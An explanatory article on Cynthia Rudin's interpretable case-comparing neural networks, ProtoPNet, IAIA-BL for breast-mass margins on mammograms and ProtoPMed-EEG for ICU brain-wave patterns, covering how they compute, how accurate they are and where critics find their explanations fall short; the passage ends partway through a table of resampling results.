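# Cynthia Rudin's interpretable models for reading mammograms and EEGs

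## How a network that compares cases reaches a diagnosis

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University. Her Interpretable Machine Learning Lab builds neural networks that classify a medical image or recording by comparing it with stored past cases, and that show the clinician those cases next to the answer. The lab has two main medical systems. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of the same name, which classifies breast masses on mammograms to help radiologists decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, which is for clinicians who read EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from critically ill patients. It sorts stretches of EEG into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else.

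Both systems are based on ProtoPNet, a network that Rudin's group built to tell bird species apart. The bird version already had most of their strengths and weaknesses. The reason for building such a network comes from an argument Rudin made at about the same time.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

A black box is a model, such as an ordinary deep neural network, whose path from input to prediction people cannot follow. The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is finished. For images, this is often a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, developers should not rely on this remedy but build interpretable models, in which the explanation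 shown is part of the calculation that produces the prediction.

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, the user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10%. Even when an explanation matches the model's outputs, it may not describe how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an "explanation" based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race.

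Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which pixels the network uses, but not how it uses them.

In medicine the particular danger is confounding, where a model uses information that correlates with the label in its data but is medically irrelevant. Rudin cites an X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which marked the type of machine. Pratt School of Engineering's *The First AI Breast Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (2022) describes a similar failure, in which a model learned to recognise the equipment of a cancer ward, rated lesions from there as more likely to be cancerous, and then performed poorly at other hospitals. Rudin grants that even a post hoc explanation would have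 exposed the network's use of "portable", so that example supports inspecting models of any kind more than it supports interpretable models in particular.

Rudin rejects as a myth the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to read the models let the team find errors in the data and improve the results by much more. Rudin also conjectures that a finite dataset usually admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called the "Rashomon set", and that if this set is large, it probably contains a model people can understand. The evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of others is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests. Images are a harder case, and the claim there rested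 largely on ProtoPNet.

### ProtoPNet step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, based their idea of an explanation on how experts talk. An expert might say that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like *that* sparrow's head. Rudin has compared the approach to a house appraiser's. An appraiser whose explanation worked like a saliency map would say only that the roof and the backyard mattered. One who used prototypes would say that the copper roof and the pool resemble those of certain neighbouring houses, and how much each adds to the price.

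The calculation runs as follows.

1. A standard image network turns the photograph (224 by 224 pixels) into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, holds a list of a few hundred numbers that summarise one region. Each list is a point in latent space, the space of numerical features in which the network measures how alike two cases are.
2. The network holds a set of prototypes, ten for each bird species. A prototype is a stored training case or, as here, part of one, in the form of a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance *d* between every patch and every prototype.
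3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when *d* is zero. This gives one map of 49 scores per prototype, which the software can enlarge and lay over the photograph as a heat map.
4. It keeps only the highest score in each map. (IAIA-BL averages the highest few.)
5. It multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds them up, which gives one total per class. A standard function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities, and the class with the highest total wins.

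In an invented example with ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, one of 2 gives about 0.4, and a perfect match gives about 9.2. The score therefore rises steeply as a patch gets very close to a prototype and hardly changes among patches that are all far away.

Suppose a small network of this kind classifies the margin, or edge, of a breast mass as either spiculated (with radiating lines) or circumscribed (clearly defined). It has three prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

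| Prototype | Squared distance of closest patch | Similarity | Points for "spiculated" | Points for "circumscribed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated, case A | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Spiculated, case B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Circumscribed, case C | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Softmax turns totals of 3.5 and 0.4 into probabilities of about 96% and 4%. A radiologist who doubts the answer can look at case A, which supplied most of the points, and judge whether the resemblance is real.

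### Where the prototypes come from

The prototypes start as points in latent space, and training adjusts them together with the weights of the image network, so nobody picks them by hand. Chen and colleagues added two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The cluster cost pulls at least one patch of each training image towards some prototype of its own class. The separation cost pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of all other classes. During this stage the final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, so a patch close to a wrong prototype lowers the correct class's score.

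At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no image attached. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same class. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this replacement cannot change a correct and reasonably confident prediction if the prototypes do not move far. A last round of training adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, because looking unlike a Brewer's sparrow is a poor reason to classify a bird as a woodpecker.

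Chen and colleagues tested six image networks on 200 bird species, with and without the prototype layer. The layer improved accuracy in two networks and reduced it in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points (from 81.5% to 78.0%). Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but made the score sheet longer. For images, these results give Rudin's position decent support. However, *This looks like what?*, a 2025 survey of 53 papers on such models by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, still lists uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons few people use them.

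Medical studies often report measures other than accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

### What the explanation guarantees

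The explanation is faithful from the similarity scores onward, because the network computes the class totals only from those scores and the weights, and anyone with a calculator could redo the sum. The earlier step, in which the image network turns pixels into points in latent space, remains opaque. A similarity of 2.4 means that two lists of numbers are close together, but it doesn't show whether this is due to the spicules, the brightness of the tissue or the grain of the scan. In that sense, a prototype network still contains a black box that produces the features, and only the steps after it are interpretable.

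Even the faithful part of the explanation is faithful only when it includes the score for every prototype. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented network that uses five prototypes to tell royal penguins from emperor penguins. One photograph scores 8 on a royal penguin's beak and 3 or less on everything else, and the network chooses "royal" by 115 points to 47. A second photograph also scores 8 on the beak, but it scores 6 and 7 on two emperor penguin prototypes, and the network chooses "emperor" by 137 to 115. A display of only the best match would show the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8, for both photographs.

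Soria and colleagues then counted how many of the top matches a user must know to rule out every other class. The average was 239 for a real bird network that started with ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and 41 for a set of small photographs with ten classes. This criterion is strict because it allows for combinations of scores that no actual image may ever produce. Still, it is a good reason to show clinicians the whole sheet, which is practical for a handful of diagnoses but not for 200 bird species.

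### When the network's similarity is not the eye's

The best-known criticism concerns the opaque step. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that the explanation works only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They trained ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs and tested both directions.

For the first direction, they took a correctly classified photograph in which, for example, a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then computed noise too faint for people to see that would move the match somewhere else. The network still classified the species correctly, but now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach. They repeated this on 200 photographs for each of two networks, and could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93%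 for the other.

For the second direction, they compressed the training photographs of half the species with JPEG, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Compressed test photographs of those species scored high against their prototypes, but the same photographs scored far lower when uncompressed. Accuracy on the uncompressed test set fell from around 80% to between 45% and 50%. The networks had learned to associate the compression traces with those species, but people could not tell this from the displayed prototypes.

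The JPEG test is more worrying for a hospital because file formats and scanners differ between sites without anyone intending harm, whereas the stomach trick requires someone to craft the noise on purpose. The test is a small example of confounding, and the explanation on the screen looked fine throughout. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people easily spot a silly match between birds but would have more trouble with medical images. Barnett and colleagues ran into this problem when they first applied plain ProtoPNet to mammograms and it reached high validation accuracy using regions with no medical relevance. Heat maps could reveal that error because they show which regions the network uses, but they are much less help when it uses a relevant region for the wrong reason.

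Hoffmann and colleagues also tried remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the stomach trick to about 30%, but accuracy on normal photographs dropped by around 20 points. Random JPEG compression during training kept accuracy on uncompressed photographs within two points of ordinary training. It made the similarity scores more stable but didn't fully solve the problem.

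In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet, with nearly 1,000 participants. The participants' ratings of how similar two patches were did not match the prototype models' scores well, and across the studies people found 60% of the explanations for *wrong* predictions convincing. The participants were lay people looking at birds, and a radiologist may well get more out of comparing margins than they did out of comparing wings.

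Rudin's circle responded by changing both the display and the mathematics. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, including Rudin, 2023) turns each prototype from a point in latent space into a small ball that holds several training patches. If all the patches in the ball share a shade of blue, the user can guess that blue matters. In the paper's user study, participants saw explanations for a model's two top classes and had to pick the one it had actually predicted. They were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's explanations, which is no better than chance, and 62.1% of the time with the new ones. The higher score is still rather low for a method meant to make the model's reasoning plain, and users still have to guess what the patches have in common.

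The gap has not closed since. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, got a newer prototype network to classify birds with 85% accuracy using prototypes taken from photographs of cars. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that resemble the input 17% more closely than those of the best earlier method, but it used automatic measures of visual similarity and no human judges. For medicine, building clinical knowledge into the comparison may be a more promising fix. IAIA-BL does this with radiologists' markings on a few training images, and *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) includes measurable features of the brain wave, such as a spike's shape and location on the scalp, in the similarity score.

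## Classifying breast masses on mammograms

A radiologist who finds a mass on a mammogram has to decide whether the patient needs a biopsy. Radiologists describe masses with BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary from the American College of Radiology, and recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 2%. This threshold is so low that most biopsies find nothing malignant. The low threshold also makes a computer's probability estimate rather useless on its own because, as Barnett and colleagues point out, a mass with a 5% chance of malignancy and one with a 95% chance both go to biopsy. They therefore built IAIA-BL to classify the mass margin first and then calculate the chance of malignancy from the margin alone.

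BI-RADS has five terms for the margin of a mass. Masses with circumscribed margins are usually benign, while spiculated margins often mean invasive cancer. An indistinct margin fades into the surrounding tissue, a microlobulated one has small scallops, and an obscured one is partly hidden by other tissue.

### Healthy tissue as a prototype

The plain ProtoPNet that the lab first tried scored well even though some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue. It classified masses in new images as spiculated because the images resembled that tissue. ProtoPNet's training rewards any patch that separates the classes, wherever it lies, and in a few hundred images some part of the background is likely to do so. For example, the density of normal breast tissue is correlated with the patient's age, which helps predict cancer.

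The problem extends beyond Duke's data. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) compared three prototype networks, including ProtoPNet but not IAIA-BL, with three black boxes on three public collections of whole mammograms. The prototype networks were competitive, and the best had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.81 and 0.86 on the three collections, compared with 0.80, 0.83 and 0.84 for the best black box.

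The prototypes were much worse than those scores suggest. Pathak and colleagues counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of its ten closest training patches covered the centre of an abnormality that radiologists had marked. Even by this lenient standard, only 28% to 36% of the prototypes were relevant. Others showed normal tissue, chest muscle or the black background, and still contributed to the prediction. The relevant ones often mixed different kinds of abnormality, so a user could not easily say what each one represented.

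### Teaching the network where to look

IAIA-BL keeps ProtoPNet's basic steps but adds information about where the evidence should be. Fides Schwartz, a radiologist on the team, drew detailed annotations on 30 training images, circling the most informative parts of each margin and tracing the rest with a line. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as 15, five for each margin type. The other training images had only a rectangle around the mass, which is far quicker to draw.

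Training then adds a penalty, the fine-annotation loss, for responses in the wrong place. Let *A* be the map of similarity scores between an image and one prototype, and let *m* be a mask that equals 0 inside the marked area and 1 everywhere else. For each annotated image, the penalty is

Σ ‖m × A‖ (over prototypes of the image's own class) + Σ ‖A‖ (over prototypes of all other classes),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of squares. Multiplying by *m* wipes out the scores inside the marked area, so a prototype of the right class pays only for responses outside it. A prototype of the wrong class pays for responding anywhere.

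Suppose a prototype scores 6 at one spot inside the marked area and 1.5 and 2 at two spots outside it. If the prototype belongs to the image's own class, the penalty is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If it belongs to another class, the 6 also counts and the penalty rises to 6.5. Only a few images have precise markings. Many have just a rectangle, which gives the network rougher guidance, and for these the same formula penalises responses outside the rectangle.

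The second important change is in how the network sums up each map. Barnett and colleagues started from VGG-16, a standard image network, and removed a layer so that it produced a 14 by 14 grid (196 patches) instead of a 7 by 7 one, because the margin takes up only a small part of the picture. ProtoPNet would keep only the highest similarity score among these patches, while IAIA-BL averages the highest nine, about 5%. A margin runs all the way round a mass, so a real match should show up in several places. Averaging probably also steadies the training, because each update draws on nine patches instead of one.

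The team gave each of three margin types (circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated) five prototypes, then removed four duplicates with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining eleven are few enough for a radiologist to read the whole score sheet. The network scores each margin type with a weighted sum of the eleven similarity scores. In one indistinct mass that it classified correctly, the blurred right side matched indistinct prototypes and the sharp left side matched circumscribed ones.

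### From margin scores to a chance of cancer

The team trains the malignancy step, a logistic regression on the three margin scores, only after the margin classifier is finished. This training doesn't change the earlier layers. If it did, the "spiculated" score could come to reflect signs of cancer other than a spiculated margin.

The result is short enough to work by hand:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

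probability of malignancy = σ((malignancy score − 155)/100), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A hypothetical mass with margin scores of −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated has a malignancy score of 160 + 50 + 120 = 330. Subtracting 155 and dividing by 100 gives 1.75, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a probability of about 0.85. The table shows the results of assigning the same three scores to different margin types.

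| Invented mass | Circumscribed | Indistinct | Spiculated | Malignancy score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly spiculated | −10 | −5 | 20 | 330 | 85% |
| Mostly indistinct | −10 | 20 | −5 | −70 | 10% |
| Mostly circumscribed | 20 | −5 | −10 | −330 | 0.8% |

Of these, only the circumscribed mass falls below the 2% threshold for a biopsy.

A radiologist can dispute specific parts of a formula like this. The weight for indistinct margins is negative, so a higher indistinct score always lowers the probability of cancer if the other two scores stay the same. Yet Moffett and colleagues, describing the same model four years later, write that indistinct margins moderately raise the likelihood. Nobody could have noticed this apparent conflict with VGG-16 alone. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although an indistinct mass can still receive a much higher probability of cancer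 than a circumscribed one, as it does in the table.

### How accurate it was at Duke

The data were 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients in Duke's health system. Four breast radiologists drew the rectangles, one radiologist labelled all the margins, and laboratory examination of the tissue determined which masses were malignant. Barnett and colleagues then dropped the 579 images of obscured masses, about half the total, because an obscured margin usually requires more imaging and is little help in judging whether the mass is malignant. They also dropped 41 microlobulated masses because there were too few to learn from. They kept 78 of the remaining 516 images for testing, all from patients who were not in the training data.

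The main results follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The malignancy figures cover 75 images.

| Model or reader | Margin AUROC | Margin agreement with the labels (kappa) | Malignancy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.74 (0.60–0.86) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 (0.848–0.974) | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | – |
| VGG-16 (black box) | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | 0.74 (0.60–0.87) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) |
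| Radiologists | – | – | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

The margin results support the claim of no loss of accuracy, at least on this test set. In the journal version, *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions* (2021), the team makes the claim for margin classification only. The comparison, if anything, favored VGG-16, since the team picked the round of training at which it did best on the test images. Moffett and colleagues later found a bug in the VGG-16 baseline. They give its corrected margin AUROC as 0.92 in one place and 0.95 in another, and IAIA-BL at least equals both. But the test set has only 78 images, and the intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be several points in either direction.

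The question remains open for malignancy. IAIA-BL scored 0.03 below VGG-16, which is well within the uncertainty. Some loss would be unsurprising, because IAIA-BL can use only the margin, while VGG-16 can use anything in the picture, including hints of the patient's age. The radiologists' lead of 0.07 is also hard to interpret. They had more information than the network, but they worked on ordinary monitors and had to estimate a probability, which they don't do in normal practice. The test included no obscured masses, so these figures don't apply to about half of the masses in Duke's own collection.

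Barnett and colleagues also note that their kappa of 0.74 is higher than the agreement between different radiologists in earlier studies, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single radiologist labelled both the training and test images, so IAIA-BL could have learned that person's habits.

In the later validation paper, Moffett and colleagues set IAIA-BL's cut-off for calling a mass malignant at a probability of 3%, close to the threshold for a biopsy. Six of the 36 Duke test images of malignant masses fell below it. A clinic that skipped biopsies for masses scoring below the cut-off would have missed those cancers. The network ranks masses fairly well, but it is not yet safe to rely on its probabilities.

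### Where the network looks

To check whether the fine annotations had worked, the team invented a measure called activation precision. They took the 5% of pixels to which a prototype responds most, about 2,500 in a 224 by 224 image, and calculated what share lay inside the area a radiologist had marked as relevant. They used only prototypes of the image's own class, and didn't require them to cover the whole margin, since one informative part of it may be enough.

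When the relevant area is the whole lesion, IAIA-BL scored 0.94 (0.92–0.97) and ProtoPNet 0.51 (0.34–0.68). This improvement deals with the original failure, in which prototypes landed on healthy tissue. When the relevant area is the part of the margin that the radiologist marked, IAIA-BL scored only 0.41 (0.39–0.45), against 0.24 (0.17–0.31) for ProtoPNet. So on average about 1,000 of the 2,500 most responsive pixels lie on the marked margin, and most of the rest lie elsewhere on the mass. The network reliably finds the lesion, but the radiologist often still has to work out which part of the margin matters.

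VGG-16 has no prototypes, so the team measured two kinds of post hoc heat map, GradCAM and GradCAM++, which scored 0.45 and 0.53 for the lesion. Barnett and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 freely uses information from outside the lesion and that nobody should use it in practice. That conclusion goes too far because, as Rudin herself argues, a post hoc heat map may misdescribe the network. The low scores could therefore come from errors in the maps. After the bug fix, the two maps scored 0.64 and 0.70. The comparison with ProtoPNet is sounder because the maps it uses are part of the models' calculations.

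### The same model at other hospitals

If such networks failed at new sites mainly because they relied on healthy tissue and other background clues, IAIA-BL should work well there. Moffett and colleagues, from the same lab, tested this by running the 2021 model on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a mammography software company.

IAIA-BL performed worse on mammograms from outside Duke. Its average AUROC for mass margins fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 (0.51–0.75) at Emory, and for indistinct margins it was 0.50, no better than chance. At iCAD, which had labelled masses only as spiculated or not, AUROC was 0.70 (0.65–0.75). VGG-16 dropped almost as far, to 0.68 at Emory and 0.72 at iCAD. For malignancy, IAIA-BL's AUROC at Emory was 0.74, down 0.10 from Duke, while VGG-16 fell by 0.08 to 0.80 and ProtoPNet by 0.19 to 0.69. One sentence of the paper gives IAIA-BL's Emory result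 as 0.84, but with the same interval as the Duke result, so this is probably a mistake. The iCAD data cannot settle how well the models predict malignancy outside Duke, because only 2 of the 449 masses were benign.

Activation precision for the lesion stayed high, at 1.00 in Emory's images and 0.92 in iCAD's. Emory's figure is somewhat inflated because radiologists there drew looser boxes, which contain more pixels. Still, the activation was clearly on the masses, even though the network misclassified many of them.

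Part of the drop in margin scores may come from the labels. One radiologist labelled all the images at Duke, several did so elsewhere, and radiologists often disagree about margins. Such disagreement cannot explain the lower malignancy scores, because the malignancy labels came from biopsies. The sites also differed in their patients and scanners: all of Emory's test images came from Hologic machines, while four-fifths of Duke's came from GE. Moffett and colleagues conclude that faithful reasoning about the right part of the image is not enough to make a model robust. This limits the case for interpretable models, because IAIA-BL held up no better than the black box. The fine annotations seem to have helped relative to ProtoPNet, but the difference is uncertain because Emory had only 27 malignant images.

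### Finer prototypes, more margins and a different task

The lab's next model, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), was designed to improve the weak score on the margin itself. It uses several grids, from 14 by 14 to 56 by 56, and assigns each prototype to one of them. A prototype on a fine grid can match a short stretch of edge instead of half the mass. The model also subtracts each map's average from its top scores, so responding everywhere does little to raise a prototype's score.

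The example images show tighter matches, and the team's radiologists found the circumscribed and spiculated prototypes compelling. But average margin AUROC fell to 0.88, against 0.95 for both IAIA-BL and VGG-16, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a larger network that is harder to train. The indistinct prototypes also often responded outside the lesion again, perhaps because healthy tissue has soft boundaries too. The more precise explanations came with a loss of accuracy in this case, though a larger dataset might remove it.

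Kim, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models*, extend the approach to all five margin types, including obscured margins, which the 2021 study left out. They also examine how the fine-annotation loss and the averaging of top patches each affect performance. In the 2021 tuning experiments, some networks trained without the fine-annotation loss were among the most accurate on validation images, but their prototypes strayed further from the lesion. The annotations therefore seem to help the network use the relevant part of the image more than they improve its accuracy.

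The lab has also built a model without prototypes that predicts cancer years ahead. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) starts from Mirai, a leading black box for this task. It keeps Mirai's first layers, which turn the images into features, and replaces the rest with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The model finds the window where the two differ most in each of two views and averages the differences into a risk score. Its AUROC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 against 0.71 for five years. These gaps are modest but statistically significant. In 183 patients for whom the model kept highlighting the same tissue from year to year, its three-year AUROC was 0.92, which is promising, though the group was small and selected. The window can also reveal mistakes. RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*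 (2024) includes a patient whose risk score was too high because one view had left out a breast implant, creating a false difference between the sides. Other groups have since built on the idea. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) tracks the most asymmetric spot across repeated screenings, and *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) found, in two datasets, that the predicted ages of a woman's two breasts differed more before a cancer diagnosis than in women who never developed cancer.

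## Classifying brain-wave patterns in intensive care

An EEG measures tiny voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and plots them as a stack of wavy lines. Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions and go unnoticed without continuous EEG monitoring, as Degano, Quintard and colleagues (2025) note in *ICU-EEG Pattern Detection by a Convolutional Neural Network*. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, the journal version of the ProtoPMed-EEG study, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) report that about 20% of severely ill patients given an EEG because of an altered mental state have seizures, and that every further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death. Nearly 40% of monitored patients have patterns that resemble seizures, and these also seem to do harm if they last.

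Someone has to read these recordings, which had a median length of 18 hours in the data behind ProtoPMed-EEG, and specialists are scarce.

### Six labels that experts often dispute

The four seizure-like patterns among ProtoPMed-EEG's six classes each combine one of two kinds of wave with one of two locations. Periodic discharges are sharp waves that recur at fairly regular intervals, with gaps between them. Rhythmic delta activity is a run of similar slow waves with no gaps. Either kind is "lateralized" if it appears mainly on one side of the brain and "generalized" if it appears on both. The sixth class, "other", covers everything else, including normal EEG and recordings too noisy to read.

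The borders between these classes are blurry. According to the ictal-interictal-injury continuum hypothesis ("ictal" means during a seizure, "interictal" between seizures), seizures and the seizure-like patterns of critically ill patients lie on one spectrum. Doctors must still decide whom to treat. *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* (2020), a study of a commercial bedside monitor, describes the seizure-like patterns as sometimes hard to tell from seizures, especially without other clinical information, and suggests that antiseizure drugs might also help some patients who have them.

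The data are 50,697 EEG samples recorded from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital between 2006 and 2020. Each sample lasts 50 seconds, and 124 raters from 18 centres labelled the middle ten seconds. Pairs of raters agreed on 52% of samples on average, with a kappa of 0.42. Two people choosing among the six labels at random would agree about 17% of the time.

Specialists disagreed especially often about seizures. Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, compared each of 20 specialists with the consensus of the other 19. The average specialist identified 52% of the consensus seizures, and only 17% of their seizure labels matched the consensus.

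The team took the label with the most votes as the truth, so every accuracy figure for these models measures agreement with a panel. The winning label need not have a majority. One recording in the published figures has 21 votes, with ten for lateralized periodic discharges and eight for seizure. The review *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* (2024) questions whether such a vote is a gold standard, since electrodes inside the skull might give a different result.

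### From brain waves to a class score

ProtoPMed-EEG starts from SPaRCNet, a black-box deep neural network that Jing and colleagues built with many of the same collaborators. SPaRCNet classifies ten seconds of EEG into the same six classes, and Jing and colleagues conclude that it matches or exceeds most experts. At equal rates of false alarms, it caught more true cases than 45% of the 20 specialists for seizures, 20% for lateralized periodic discharges and 75% for lateralized rhythmic delta activity. It beat more than half of them only on the two rhythmic patterns, so "matches" is fairer than "exceeds". However, its probabilities were better calibrated than those of at least 80% of the specialists in every class.

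Barnett and colleagues removed the last layer of SPaRCNet, which turns 255 numbers into class probabilities. They cut each 50-second sample into five ten-second pieces, ran each piece through the remaining layers and joined the five results into one list of 1,275 numbers, which is the sample's position in latent space.

The model then compares this list, *f*, with the list *p* of each prototype:

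similarity = (f · p) / (‖f‖ ‖p‖) = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0. (The network also multiplies the result by 64, a constant that the clinician's screen leaves out.) A similarity of 0.911 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees.

ProtoPNet and IAIA-BL compare patches of an image, but this comparison uses the whole sample, so the display cannot mark which waves produced the match. The similarity also depends on 50 seconds of EEG, while the screen shows only ten seconds of the waveform, along with a ten-minute chart of the strength of each frequency.

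The model has 45 prototypes. Thirty are single-class prototypes, five for each of the six classes. The other 15 are dual-class prototypes, one for each pair of classes, and represent recordings that fall between two patterns. A weight called the affinity links each prototype to each class. For a single-class prototype, training starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −1 for the other five. A dual-class prototype starts with 1 for both of its classes.

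The team follows ProtoPNet's training steps of clustering, replacing each prototype with a real case and then adjusting the final weights, but repeats the cycle several times. To discourage duplicates, it adds a penalty for prototypes that point in similar directions. Only the 10,641 training samples with at least 20 expert votes can become prototypes. This is sensible, because a clinician who compares a patient with a stored case needs to know what pattern that case shows. The screen also shows how the experts voted on the stored case.

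In the published example of the screen, the model classifies a recording as lateralized periodic discharges with a probability of 0.97. The three prototypes shown contribute to that class as follows.

| Prototype on display | Similarity | Affinity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |
| Total | | | 1.143 |

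(The third product comes to 0.416 with the rounded figures.) Of the prototypes on the screen, the one least like the recording adds the most to the class score, because it has the highest affinity for the class. A clinician who looked only at the closest match would miss this. The score also includes 42 other prototypes that the screen doesn't show, so it gives the kind of partial explanation that Soria and colleagues warned about.

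Barnett and colleagues suggest that the dual-class prototypes could help doctors choose treatments. Lateralized periodic discharges that recur twice a second are more dangerous than those that recur once a second, and the faster ones tend to match the prototype between that pattern and seizure. A doctor might reserve intravenous anaesthetics for patients with the faster discharges and give milder drugs to the rest. The idea is plausible, but the study measured how well people and models classify patterns and did not follow any treatment decisions.

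### Accuracy against the black box

The test set is the same for both models. The table gives AUROC and a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Class | AUROC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUROC, SPaRCNet | Precision-recall area, ProtoPMed-EEG | Precision-recall area, SPaRCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
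| Generalized periodic discharges | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Weighted average | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. For seizures, this area is only 0.25, compared with an AUROC of 0.87, because seizures make up just 549 of the 35,740 segments in the test set (1.5%). A hypothetical detector that caught 80% of the seizures and raised a false alarm on 10% of everything else would flag 439 seizures and about 3,500 other segments, for a precision of 11%.

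A random ranking would score about 0.015 on this measure, so 0.25 is far better than chance. Most of the specialists' seizure calls were also wrong by the panel's standard. Still, a ward that used the model as a seizure alarm on similar data would get many false alarms or miss many seizures.

ProtoPMed-EEG has a small lead in nearly every row. Barnett and colleagues call its superiority statistically significant (p < 0.001) and say the finding held whether they resampled the test data by sample or by patient. The preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, makes the same claim, but the numbers in its appendix do not support it.

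In resampling, the analyst randomly draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and scores both models on it. This is repeated a thousand times. If one model scores higher nearly every time, its lead is unlikely to be luck. Drawing individual segments assumes that each one is independent evidence, which is far from true here because all the test segments come from only 761 patients.

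Many of the segments are also near-copies of each other. According to the supplement to Jing and colleagues' paper, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023), an algorithm found stretches of recording in which the signal stayed much the same, and the team copied the experts' label for one segment to all the others in its stretch. This increased the number of labelled segments from 9,129 to 71,982, or about eight for each one that experts had labelled. The test set is roughly half of these.

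Drawing whole patients avoids the problem. The table shows how often ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher AUROC under each method.

| Class | Drawing segments | Drawing patients |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 80.6% | 70.4% |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 100% | 96.4% |
| Generalized periodic discharges | 100% | 77.4% |
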